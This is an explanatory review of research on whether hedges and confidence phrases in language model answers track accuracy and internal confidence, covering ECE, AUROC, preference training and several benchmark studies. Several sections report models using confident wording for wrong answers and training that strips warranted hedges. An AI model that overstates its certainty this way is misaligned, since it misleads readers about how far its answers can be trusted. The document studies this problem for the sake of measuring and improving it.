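# Do hedges and confidence phrases in language model answers track accuracy?

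## What it means for a hedge to be calibrated

Some answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, include phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I think", though many give no indication of confidence. Readers who cannot check an answer have little else to judge it by. Researchers therefore study whether the wording tracks accuracy, and they borrow the term "calibrated" from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The phrases in a language model's answers can be tested in a similar way.

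Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use the example of a question about the capital of Mauritania. A model can give the right answer as "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". A reader who doesn't know the capital learns the same name from each, but only the "maybe" gives her an explicit reason to look it up. Whether that reason is a good one depends on how often the model is right when it writes "maybe". Calibration describes how a model uses a phrase across many answers, so it cannot be judged from one.

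### Markers and their neighbours

A marker is any word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is; research papers usually call it an "epistemic marker". A hedge is a marker of doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly", and a confidence phrase is a marker of certainty, such as "I'm sure". Zhou and colleagues call hedges weakeners and confidence phrases strengtheners. A plain statement, such as "It's Nouakchott", contains no such word or phrase, but experiments suggest that readers take it as confident. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) counts the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own.

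Linguists distinguish more types of phrase. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) classifies "I think" as a plausibility shield, which lowers the speaker's commitment, and "undoubtedly" as a booster. "We realize it's" contains a factive verb, which presupposes that the answer is true. "Wikipedia says" names a source, and phrases of that type can strengthen or weaken a claim. People also hedge for social reasons. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of the psychology, describes doctors who call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, to soften the news. If a model learned this habit from human text, some of its hedges would be unrelated to its chance of being right.

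A disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor" or "consult a professional", is a caution about the source or use of an answer, and it may not indicate how likely the answer is to be right. A refusal offers no answer to grade, so researchers have to decide how to score it. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, leave refusals out when they measure calibration, but treat them as answers with zero confidence when they measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Refusals can also be hard to tell from hedges. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, asked annotators to separate answers that admit ignorance from answers that express doubt. Many of the chatbot's replies began with "I don't know, but" and then gave an answer, and the annotators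 labelled these inconsistently.

A confidence score is a number or level that the model states for its own answer, such as "confidence: 8 out of 10". With a score, researchers don't have to translate words into numbers. But as Tao and colleagues point out, people rarely ask a chatbot for a score, so good scores do not help a reader who sees only "I think".

### Accuracy, internal confidence and wording

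Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Internal confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is, whatever its wording. Researchers take it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text it generates, or from how consistently it answers when they sample it again. Liu and Cohan use resampling. They put the same question to the model *K* more times, and a second model judges whether each new response contradicts the original sentence:

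$$\text{internal confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradicting responses}}{K}$$

Two contradictions in ten samples give 0.8. The remaining quantity is the confidence the wording conveys, which is the probability a reader would infer from it.

An answer's wording can match the model's internal confidence even when the answer is wrong. One of the outputs that Zhou and colleagues collected for *Relying on the Unreliable* expressed confidence that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. If ten further samples all gave Dar es Salaam, internal confidence would be 1 and the confident wording would match it, but the answer would still be wrong. If six of the ten gave Dodoma instead, the wording would match neither the model's internal confidence nor the correct answer.

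Linguistic calibration is agreement between the confidence an answer's wording conveys and how often answers worded that way are correct. Mielke and colleagues gave an early definition for chatbots. Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence the wording conveys and the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that faithfulness is the more attainable goal. They reason that a model may be unable to distinguish its false firm beliefs from its true ones, but it already contains information about how firm they are. They call the confident errors that remain "honest mistakes". Faithfulness does seem more attainable, but a faithfully calibrated answer can still mislead a reader when the model is confident and wrong.

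Conversely, a model's hedges could track accuracy but fail to reflect its internal confidence in the particular answer. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. Since models do worse on rare names, these hedges could track accuracy fairly well.

Simple arithmetic connects the two definitions. For all the answers that share a phrase:

$$\text{conveyed} - \text{accuracy} = (\text{conveyed} - \text{internal}) + (\text{internal} - \text{accuracy})$$

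Suppose readers take "I'm certain" to mean 95% confidence, but the model's internal confidence, estimated by resampling, is 80%, and only 65% of its answers are right. The phrase then overstates accuracy by 30 percentage points. Half of that gap arises because the wording expresses more confidence than the model has internally, and half because the internal confidence exceeds the model's accuracy. Wording that matched the internal confidence would remove only the first half.

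### Level and ranking

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts *n* answers into *M* groups, called bins, by their confidence. In each bin she takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy, ignores its sign, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

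Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For verbal markers, each phrase can be a bin, and its confidence is the number readers attach to the phrase. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Because the formula uses the absolute difference between acc and conf, an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same score.

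Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether "certain" answers are right as often as the word implies. It doesn't measure whether "certain" answers are right more often than "I think" answers, which Yona and colleagues call "discrimination". They give the extreme case of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

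The standard measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A moderate AUROC is less useful than one might expect. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an error rate of 25% and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, the model had to give up 52% of its right ones.

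An invented set of 100 answers shows how level and ranking separate.

| Wording | Answers | Right | Share right | Readers hear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain" | 40 | 26 | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| Plain statement | 40 | 24 | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| "I think" | 20 | 7 | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

The accuracies fall in the same order as the confidence that readers hear, so the ranking holds. The level is badly off:

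$$\text{ECE} = 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.27$$

Pairing each of the 57 right answers with each of the 43 wrong ones gives 2,451 pairs. The right answer has the more confident wording in 1,066 of them, and the two tie in 839. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the improvement over chance comes from "I think", since "certain" answers are only five percentage points more accurate than plain ones.

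Hedges and confidence phrases can help a reader find wrong answers and still mislead her about how many answers are right. Checking only the 20 "I think" answers is a good use of her time, because 13 of them are wrong. But the wording of the other 80 leads her to expect 74 correct answers, and only 50 are correct.

Conversely, hedges can be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model opened all 100 answers with "I can't say for sure, but I think it's". People take that phrase to mean a probability of about 0.57, according to a table compiled by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. If 57 answers were right, the ECE would be zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5, and the phrase wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to check first.

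### The numbers people attach to phrases

The ECE of 0.27 assumes that readers take the answers to mean 95%, 90% and 50% confidence. Psychologists have studied for decades what probabilities people attach to such phrases, and Duan and colleagues pooled several of these studies into values for 115 phrases. "Certain" is 0.96, "I think it's" is 0.63, "think" is 0.49 and "maybe" is 0.45. Some of the ratings used a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1, so the second decimal isn't very reliable. If readers take "I think" to mean 63% instead of 50%, the ECE in the example rises to about 0.30. The AUROC stays at 0.61 because it depends only on how the phrases rank. The 90% for plain statements is the least certain of the assumed values, since the table has no entry for answers without a confidence phrase.

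People agree more on how hedging phrases rank than on the probability each one conveys. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Across 14 expressions, the most common response rose with the strength of the phrase. But Teigen reports that individuals differ more than most of them realise. In one study, they read "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports with phrases such as "very likely". Readers who saw only the words gave ranges that overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the numbers beside the words raised the overlap to 66%.

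Even the ranking of phrases by certainty is less reliable in running text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), annotators judged which of two texts expressed more certainty, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Because readers interpret hedges differently, a model can be well calibrated for the average reader and still mislead many others. This affects every ECE that researchers compute from words. Tao and colleagues concede that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% or as 70%, yet they use the average rating as the true value. They also screened out ratings far from the mean, and kept 12,762 of 50,000, so their ratings vary less than a real audience's would. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) instead treats each phrase as a distribution of probabilities. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" may both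 centre on 50%, but "maybe" has a much wider spread.

### How preference training works

A model's choice between "It's" and "I think it's" depends partly on how its developers trained it. They start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests, ties the scores to the choices:

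$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step is optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead applies the same formula directly to the language model, using the pairs of answers that raters compared.

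Optimization can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose "It's Nouakchott" over "I think it's Nouakchott" 60% of the time. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a reward score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, the mathematical optimum multiplies the original odds of the plain version by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to hedge half of these answers would end up hedging about one in 59. Real training seldom reaches the optimum, and reward models score whole answers instead of single phrases, so the figure indicates the direction of the effect more than its size.

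The answer's correctness affects this calculation only through the rater's choice. If raters also prefer the unhedged version when the answer is wrong, perhaps because they don't know the capital of Mauritania themselves, training removes hedges from wrong answers as well as right ones.

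## Tests of markers against correct answers

The most direct way to test a marker is to ask a model questions with known answers, group the replies by the phrases they contain, and count how many in each group are right. This doesn't require an estimate of the model's internal confidence, which other studies compare with its wording. But researchers have to get the model to use markers and then find them in its text, and both steps affect the results.

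### The models of 2023

Between June and November 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, on 284 exam questions. All nine models are long out of date, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The researchers used 49 prompts. One only posed the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to show how certain it was, and 16 asked for both. Each model got every question with every prompt, for a total of 125,244 queries.

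When the prompt contained only the question, 5% of answers had a marker. Asking for reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking for markers raised it to 65%. Excluding the question-only prompt, an average of 20% of answers had a confidence phrase and 14% had a hedge. Others had phrases expressing intermediate confidence.

Answers with a confidence phrase were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. The markers therefore helped a little in ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The AUROC for these two groups alone, calculated from each group's share of answers and accuracy, is about 0.60. In the phrase table that Duan and colleagues compiled, "confident" is 0.90 and "certain" is 0.96, so the confidence phrases overstated accuracy by around 40 percentage points. The hedges were much closer to the actual accuracy. The most common was "I'm not sure", and "not sure" is 0.42 in the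 table, about ten points above the accuracy of the hedged answers.

Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of wrong answers contained a confidence phrase. Combined with the other figures, this implies that the models were right about 45% of the time overall. A reader who saw a confidence phrase could raise her estimate of the chance that the answer was right by only about eight percentage points.

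Even that modest ranking may overstate how well the markers track accuracy, because the two accuracies pool answers from all nine models. LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, two of the smaller models, used more hedges than confidence phrases, while most of the others used more confidence phrases. If weaker models produced more than their share of the hedges, hedged answers would be less accurate on average even if no single model hedged more on the questions it got wrong. That part of the difference would not help someone who uses only one model judge which of its answers are correct.

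### Default and requested hedges

The 2023 models rarely used markers unprompted, so the 53% and 32% mostly describe how models respond to an instruction such as "incorporate a hedge or a strengthener", which few users write. Tao and colleagues measured the effect of an instruction on ten newer models by asking them questions from SimpleQA, first plainly and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. SimpleQA is a set of hard, short factual questions, of which GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right.

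Researchers trained a small language model on human ratings of hedged sentences to turn wording into numbers. Its ratings typically differed from the average human rating by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5, prompted to do the same task, was off by about 14 points.

| Model | ECE, plain question | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
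| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The instruction improved both measures for all ten models, though it barely did so for GPT-5. GPT-5's confidence scores reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions, so they contained information about its errors that its hedges didn't convey. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence scores were at chance (0.49), but its requested hedges reached 0.82.

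Some of the improvement may come from refusals. If a model responded to the instruction by refusing its hardest questions, both scores would improve even if it hedged no better than before. AUROC would rise because refusals count as zero confidence and most of them would replace wrong answers. ECE, which excludes refusals, would fall because the remaining questions would be easier, bringing the model's accuracy closer to its confident wording.

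The ECE also depends on how hard the questions are. With plain questions, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.48 on SimpleQA but 0.25 on NQ-Open, an easier set on which it gets nearly 60% right. Confident wording raises the ECE less when most answers are correct, so a low ECE on easy questions is weak evidence that a model's markers will be well calibrated on hard ones.

### Whether a phrase keeps its accuracy

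It would matter less that models use phrases differently from people if each model were at least consistent. Suppose a model's "fairly certain" answers were right 60% of the time on every subject. A regular user could learn that number, or software could translate the phrase for her. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models are consistent in this sense. They define "marker confidence" as the observed accuracy of a model *M* on a dataset *D* when it uses a marker *W*:

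$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{\text{number of right answers containing } W}{\text{number of answers containing } W}$$

Nothing in this definition depends on what people take the phrase to mean.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets that covered common sense, arithmetic, medicine, law and mixed exam subjects. They prompted the models to include exactly one marker in each answer. They measured each marker's accuracy on one set of questions and used it to predict accuracy on new ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.08 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.18 when they came from a different one. The latter was slightly worse than the 0.17 for models that stated a confidence score from 0 to 100.

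The accuracy of answers containing a given marker varied a lot between datasets. The standard deviation averaged 23% of the mean, so if answers with a marker were right 70% of the time overall, that figure would typically vary by about 16 points in either direction. Markers tended to be less accurate on datasets where the model was less accurate overall, with an average correlation of 0.76. A well-calibrated model would use "fairly certain" less often on hard subjects, so that answers with the phrase were right equally often on easy and hard ones. These models apparently adjusted their wording too little for difficulty.

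Liu and colleagues also ranked the markers by accuracy within each dataset and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.21, and the highest for any model was 0.37, for Qwen2.5-32B. A marker's rank, like its accuracy level, therefore seems to carry over poorly from one dataset to another. Sampling noise does not seem to explain the low correlation, because the average was still 0.21 when they raised the minimum number of uses per marker from ten to a hundred.

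The markers' similar accuracies may better explain the low correlation of 0.21. Among markers used at least a hundred times, the standard deviation of accuracy within a dataset was only 12% of the mean. A shift of a few points can change the order of near-synonyms such as "fairly certain" and "quite sure", so the low correlation doesn't mean that "certain" and "unsure" regularly switch order.

The exam format also narrows the differences in accuracy between markers, which leaves less room for hedges to prove useful. Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure that only 4 of their 49 model-dataset pairings included a marker with accuracy below 10%. But three of the seven datasets consisted of yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. A model that gives its best guess should almost never fall to 10% on those, however strongly it hedges. On open questions, such as a request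 for a date or a name, an answer marked "maybe" can easily be wrong nine times out of ten.

Among the seven models, the more accurate ones had more stable markers (a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and variation across datasets). This is a small sample. The models are also old by now, so current ones may well be more consistent.

### Fitting values to a model's phrases

If a model's phrases don't mean what people mean by them, researchers can try to learn the model's meanings. Duan and colleagues built a method for this, called VOCAL, which builds on their table of the values people assign to 115 phrases. Some entries in the table are odd. For example, "absolutely certain", at 0.92, ranks below "certain", probably because the ratings came from different studies.

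The researchers first prompted models to answer questions using phrases from the table and to list the phrases they had used. Software then averaged the values that people had given those phrases. In one medical case, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a wrong answer that scored about 0.8, because it wrote that it was "fairly confident" (0.76) of a diagnosis and named the "most likely" (0.85) cause.

Next, Duan and colleagues checked whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. The human values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of school science questions, they also beat two standard estimates of the model's uncertainty that require sampling several answers. They did worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, where the AUROC was 0.41. This means that when one answer was right and the other wrong,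 the wrong one had the more confident wording about 59% of the time.

The last step replaces the human values with values fitted to the model's own record. Let *z* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c̄* be the average value of the phrases in it. Using 300 questions from each dataset, VOCAL looks for the phrase values that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

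$$-z \log \bar{c} - (1 - z)\log(1 - \bar{c})$$

The loss is large when high-value phrases appear in wrong answers or low-value phrases appear in right ones. If a phrase always appears alone and a share *a* of the answers containing it are right, then giving it the value *c* produces an average loss of −*a* log *c* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *c*). This loss is smallest when *c* = *a*, so the fitted value is the phrase's observed accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call marker confidence.

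VOCAL adds a way to divide credit among several phrases in one answer. It also has a smoothing term that pulls together the values of phrases with similar wording, so that data on common phrases can help estimate the values of rare ones. Similar wording is a crude guide to meaning, though, since "likely" and "unlikely" share most of their letters but mean opposite things.

On held-out questions, the fitted values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on arithmetic from 0.41 to about 0.6. The best results elsewhere were around 0.72, but GPT-4o's AUROC on trivia questions was only 0.57. Values fitted to one model also worked on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on the science questions, so the models' wording seems to have some patterns in common. The method needs a fair amount of data. In one test, 100 training examples gave an AUROC of about 0.52, barely above chance, and 500 gave 0.60.

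The fitted values for single phrases are much less trustworthy than these averages. For GPT-4o on the science questions, "very likely" had a fitted value of 0.36, against 0.85 for people, the kind of contrast that the paper's title refers to. But "likely" was exactly 0, which would mean that such answers were never right and more plausibly reflects very few examples. "Because", which is barely a marker, also got 0.36. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "highly probable" was 1.00 and "highly likely" was 0.01. These values give only weak support to the claim that "very likely" means "uncertain" to a model. The evidence that fitted values rank answers better than human ones is stronger, because it comes from new questions.

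With enough graded answers, the level of confidence is easier to correct than the ranking of answers by confidence. A standard statistical correction cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4o's fitted scores on three datasets from 0.13 to 0.03. This helps software that can read the phrases and display a corrected number, but it doesn't help a person reading a chat window, who still takes "very likely" to mean about 85%.

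### How the researchers find markers

The groups that ran these tests counted different things. Zhou and colleagues searched the answers for 76 fixed patterns for confidence phrases and 105 for hedges, revising the patterns over six rounds until hand checks showed they were more than 90% accurate. Their second most common hedge was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", with 1,931 occurrences, and they also counted "I don't know". Both can open a refusal. If refusals are scored as wrong answers, they lower the measured accuracy of hedges even though the model gave no hedged answer. The hedge "seems unlikely" could describe an option that the model is ruling out, which would support the answer it chose. The confidence phrases included "certainty level: high", which is really a confidence score.

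Liu and colleagues asked each model to pick out the marker in its own answer, and used GPT-4o mini when that failed. This catches phrases that a fixed list would miss, but it relies on the models to recognise their own hedges. Duan and colleagues also had the models report their own phrases, which is probably why "because", "choice" and "important" were counted as markers. Their prompt also supplied the vocabulary, so GPT-4o's "very likely" may relate to accuracy differently when the model uses it unprompted.

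Tao and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of using lists of markers. They trained their scorer on sentences that language models had written on request at set levels of confidence, so it may be less reliable on the looser wording of ordinary chat. Because detection methods vary this much, a difference between papers in the accuracy of hedges could come from the detection as easily as from the models.

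### Choosing words for a known probability

Markers could also be miscalibrated because a model matches words to the wrong probabilities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this separately by having nine models describe forecasts they were given, so that they never had to judge their own answers. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood of the event, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the certainty of the forecast, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

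The score is based on the share of pairs in which the stronger phrase went with the higher number, with a penalty for models that left some phrases unused. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's words also fitted the probability ranges that experts have set for them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. A poor grasp of probability words is therefore unlikely to explain any misplaced hedges in GPT-5.4's own answers. More plausible explanations are that it misjudges its own accuracy or that it doesn't express its doubts, perhaps because of its training.

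On the certainty of the forecast, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", even when the prompt gave them the relevant statistics. This result is harder to interpret because, for forecasts near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from less than 2 to about 7 percentage points, and there is no standard in ordinary English for whether 7 points is "somewhat" or "highly" certain. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers compared its words with the variance of the forecasts instead of their original measure of concentration.

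### Declining to answer

A model that is unsure can also decline to answer, and the best data on recent models concern this choice. In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and gives zero for declining. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate":

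$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

The denominator includes questions the model declined to answer, so the rate measures how often the model guesses when it can't give the right answer.

Models differ widely on this measure. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* put Gemini 3 Pro at 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48%, although newer models have since replaced both.

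The rate can also change quickly from one generation to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Declining questions at random would have removed right answers along with wrong ones. Unless greater knowledge made up for such losses, GPT-6 Astra declined mainly questions it would have answered wrongly, so it had some ability to identify its likely errors.

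A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model's hedges track accuracy, because the formula ignores wording. Suppose a model can't answer 40 questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to each, beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If the grader treats these as answers, the rate is 100%, the same as for a model that writes "I'm certain" 40 times, even though only the first model warns its readers. Another model might decline 38 of the 40 and score 5%, but present its two wrong answers and all its right ones with the same complete confidence. Its readers would see fewer errors but couldn't use the wording to spot them.

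The index can even discourage useful hedges. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so it scores better by declining whenever *p* is below one half. With a 30% chance of being right, it loses 0.4 points on average by answering. But for a reader who can check the answer, "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" is a better start than no answer, even if it has only a 30% chance of being right.

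## Tests of markers against the model's own confidence

When a model writes "I'm certain" and is wrong, checking the answer's accuracy can't show whether the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Researchers test this by comparing the wording with an estimate of internal confidence, which they usually get by sampling several answers to the same question.

### Counting contradictions

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses the contradiction count from the first section, with 20 further samples. In the paper's example, if the original answer to "When was Barack Obama born?" is "1961", then "I think he was born in 1961" agrees with it and "Probably 1955" contradicts it. Hedges in the new samples don't affect the count, because only the year is compared.

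Suppose 14 of the 20 samples give 1961, four give another year, and two name only his birthplace. Yona and colleagues' formula counts four contradictions, so internal confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Liu and Cohan count a sample as half a contradiction if the judge finds that it neither supports nor contradicts the answer. The two birthplace samples therefore add one contradiction, and confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

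The judging seems reliable. Liu and Cohan compared their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with human annotators on 300 examples, and it was right 98% of the time. The sampling is noisier. If a model contradicts itself 20% of the time, an estimate for a single answer from 20 samples will typically be off by about nine percentage points. The estimate also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it would appear certain of everything.

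### Consistent errors

A model that repeats a mistake in every sample gets an internal confidence of 1. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer "self-consistent" if 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On school science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in the larger models.

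Step-by-step reasoning may add to the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that such reasoning makes errors more consistent. The paper also cites Ding's finding that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Some agreement on such questions reflects an option's position more than its content, since shuffling the options cut the majority answer's accuracy from 50% to 29%.

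### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues score a response by comparing how decisive each claim sounds with the model's internal confidence in it. Decisiveness is their term for the confidence that the wording conveys. For a response with *n* claims *A*:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}(A) - \text{internal confidence}(A)\bigr|$$

If the model's internal confidence in the Obama answer is 0.80, "He was born in 1961" scores 0.80, because its decisiveness is about 1. "He was probably born in 1961" scores 0.90 if readers take "probably" to mean 70%. A hedge that readers take to mean 20% would score only 0.40, because the formula penalises too much doubt as well as too little.

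A simple average of these scores favours models that are usually confident, since a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average internal confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence and give each bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, all long since replaced. With a plain prompt, the models produced no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Some hedging was warranted, because even the most confident model had an average internal confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works. When the prompt told the models to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA, and the other results ranged from 0.51 to 0.63.

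The 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. A model that worded every answer so that readers heard 50% would score 0.75, even though its hedges would carry no information about its internal confidence:

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1 - |0.5 - c|\bigr)\,dc = 0.75$$

Gemini Ultra could therefore have improved its score by hedging more often, even without choosing the right answers to hedge. Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence in two of their best-scoring tests.

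*MetaFaith* (2025) extended the measurements to 16 models and 10 datasets. It proposes a prompt that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. This prompt made the model's wording match its own confidence more closely.

### Whether a model has a code of its own

The faithfulness score depends on what people take a phrase to mean. A model could do badly on it and still be consistent, for example by writing "perhaps" only when its internal confidence is high. Liu and Cohan tested whether models have such a code. They define "marker internal confidence" as a model's average internal confidence over the *S* sentences in which it uses a marker *W* on a dataset *D*:

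$$\text{MIC}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ containing } W}\text{internal confidence}_M(s)$$

The definition resembles the accuracy per marker in the previous section, with internal confidence in place of accuracy.

The researchers tested 13 models on 11 datasets, including trivia, science exams and tests of logical inference. The prompt told the models to hedge their answers and to use at most one marker per sentence. Another model extracted the markers, and the researchers kept those used at least ten times. They then calculated seven measures of stability. The table below shows six of them for three models. The row without plain statements shows the ranking measure recalculated after removing answers with no marker.

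| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value predicts internal confidence on new questions, same dataset | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Average error on a different dataset | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Spread of one marker's values across datasets, relative to their mean | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Spread of different markers' values within a dataset, relative to their mean | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
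| Correlation of marker rankings between datasets | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of rankings without plain statements | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of a marker's value with accuracy across datasets | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The markers' values lie close together. If GPT-5's markers average 0.80 on some dataset, a spread of 0.16 means that a typical marker is within about 13 percentage points of that average. Liu and Cohan argue that this isn't because the models were equally confident about everything, since internal confidence ranged from 0 to 1 on most tasks, but a few extreme answers could produce that range. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly all its answers consistently, all its markers would have values near 1, however it chose them. Its prediction errors would then be small and its marker rankings mostly noise, which is roughly what the table shows.

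The values also drift between tasks. Liu and Cohan give figures for several of Qwen3-32B's hedges, including these on PopQA, on HaluEval (where the model judges whether a response contains a hallucination) and on SciQ, the school science questions:

| Marker | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
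| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

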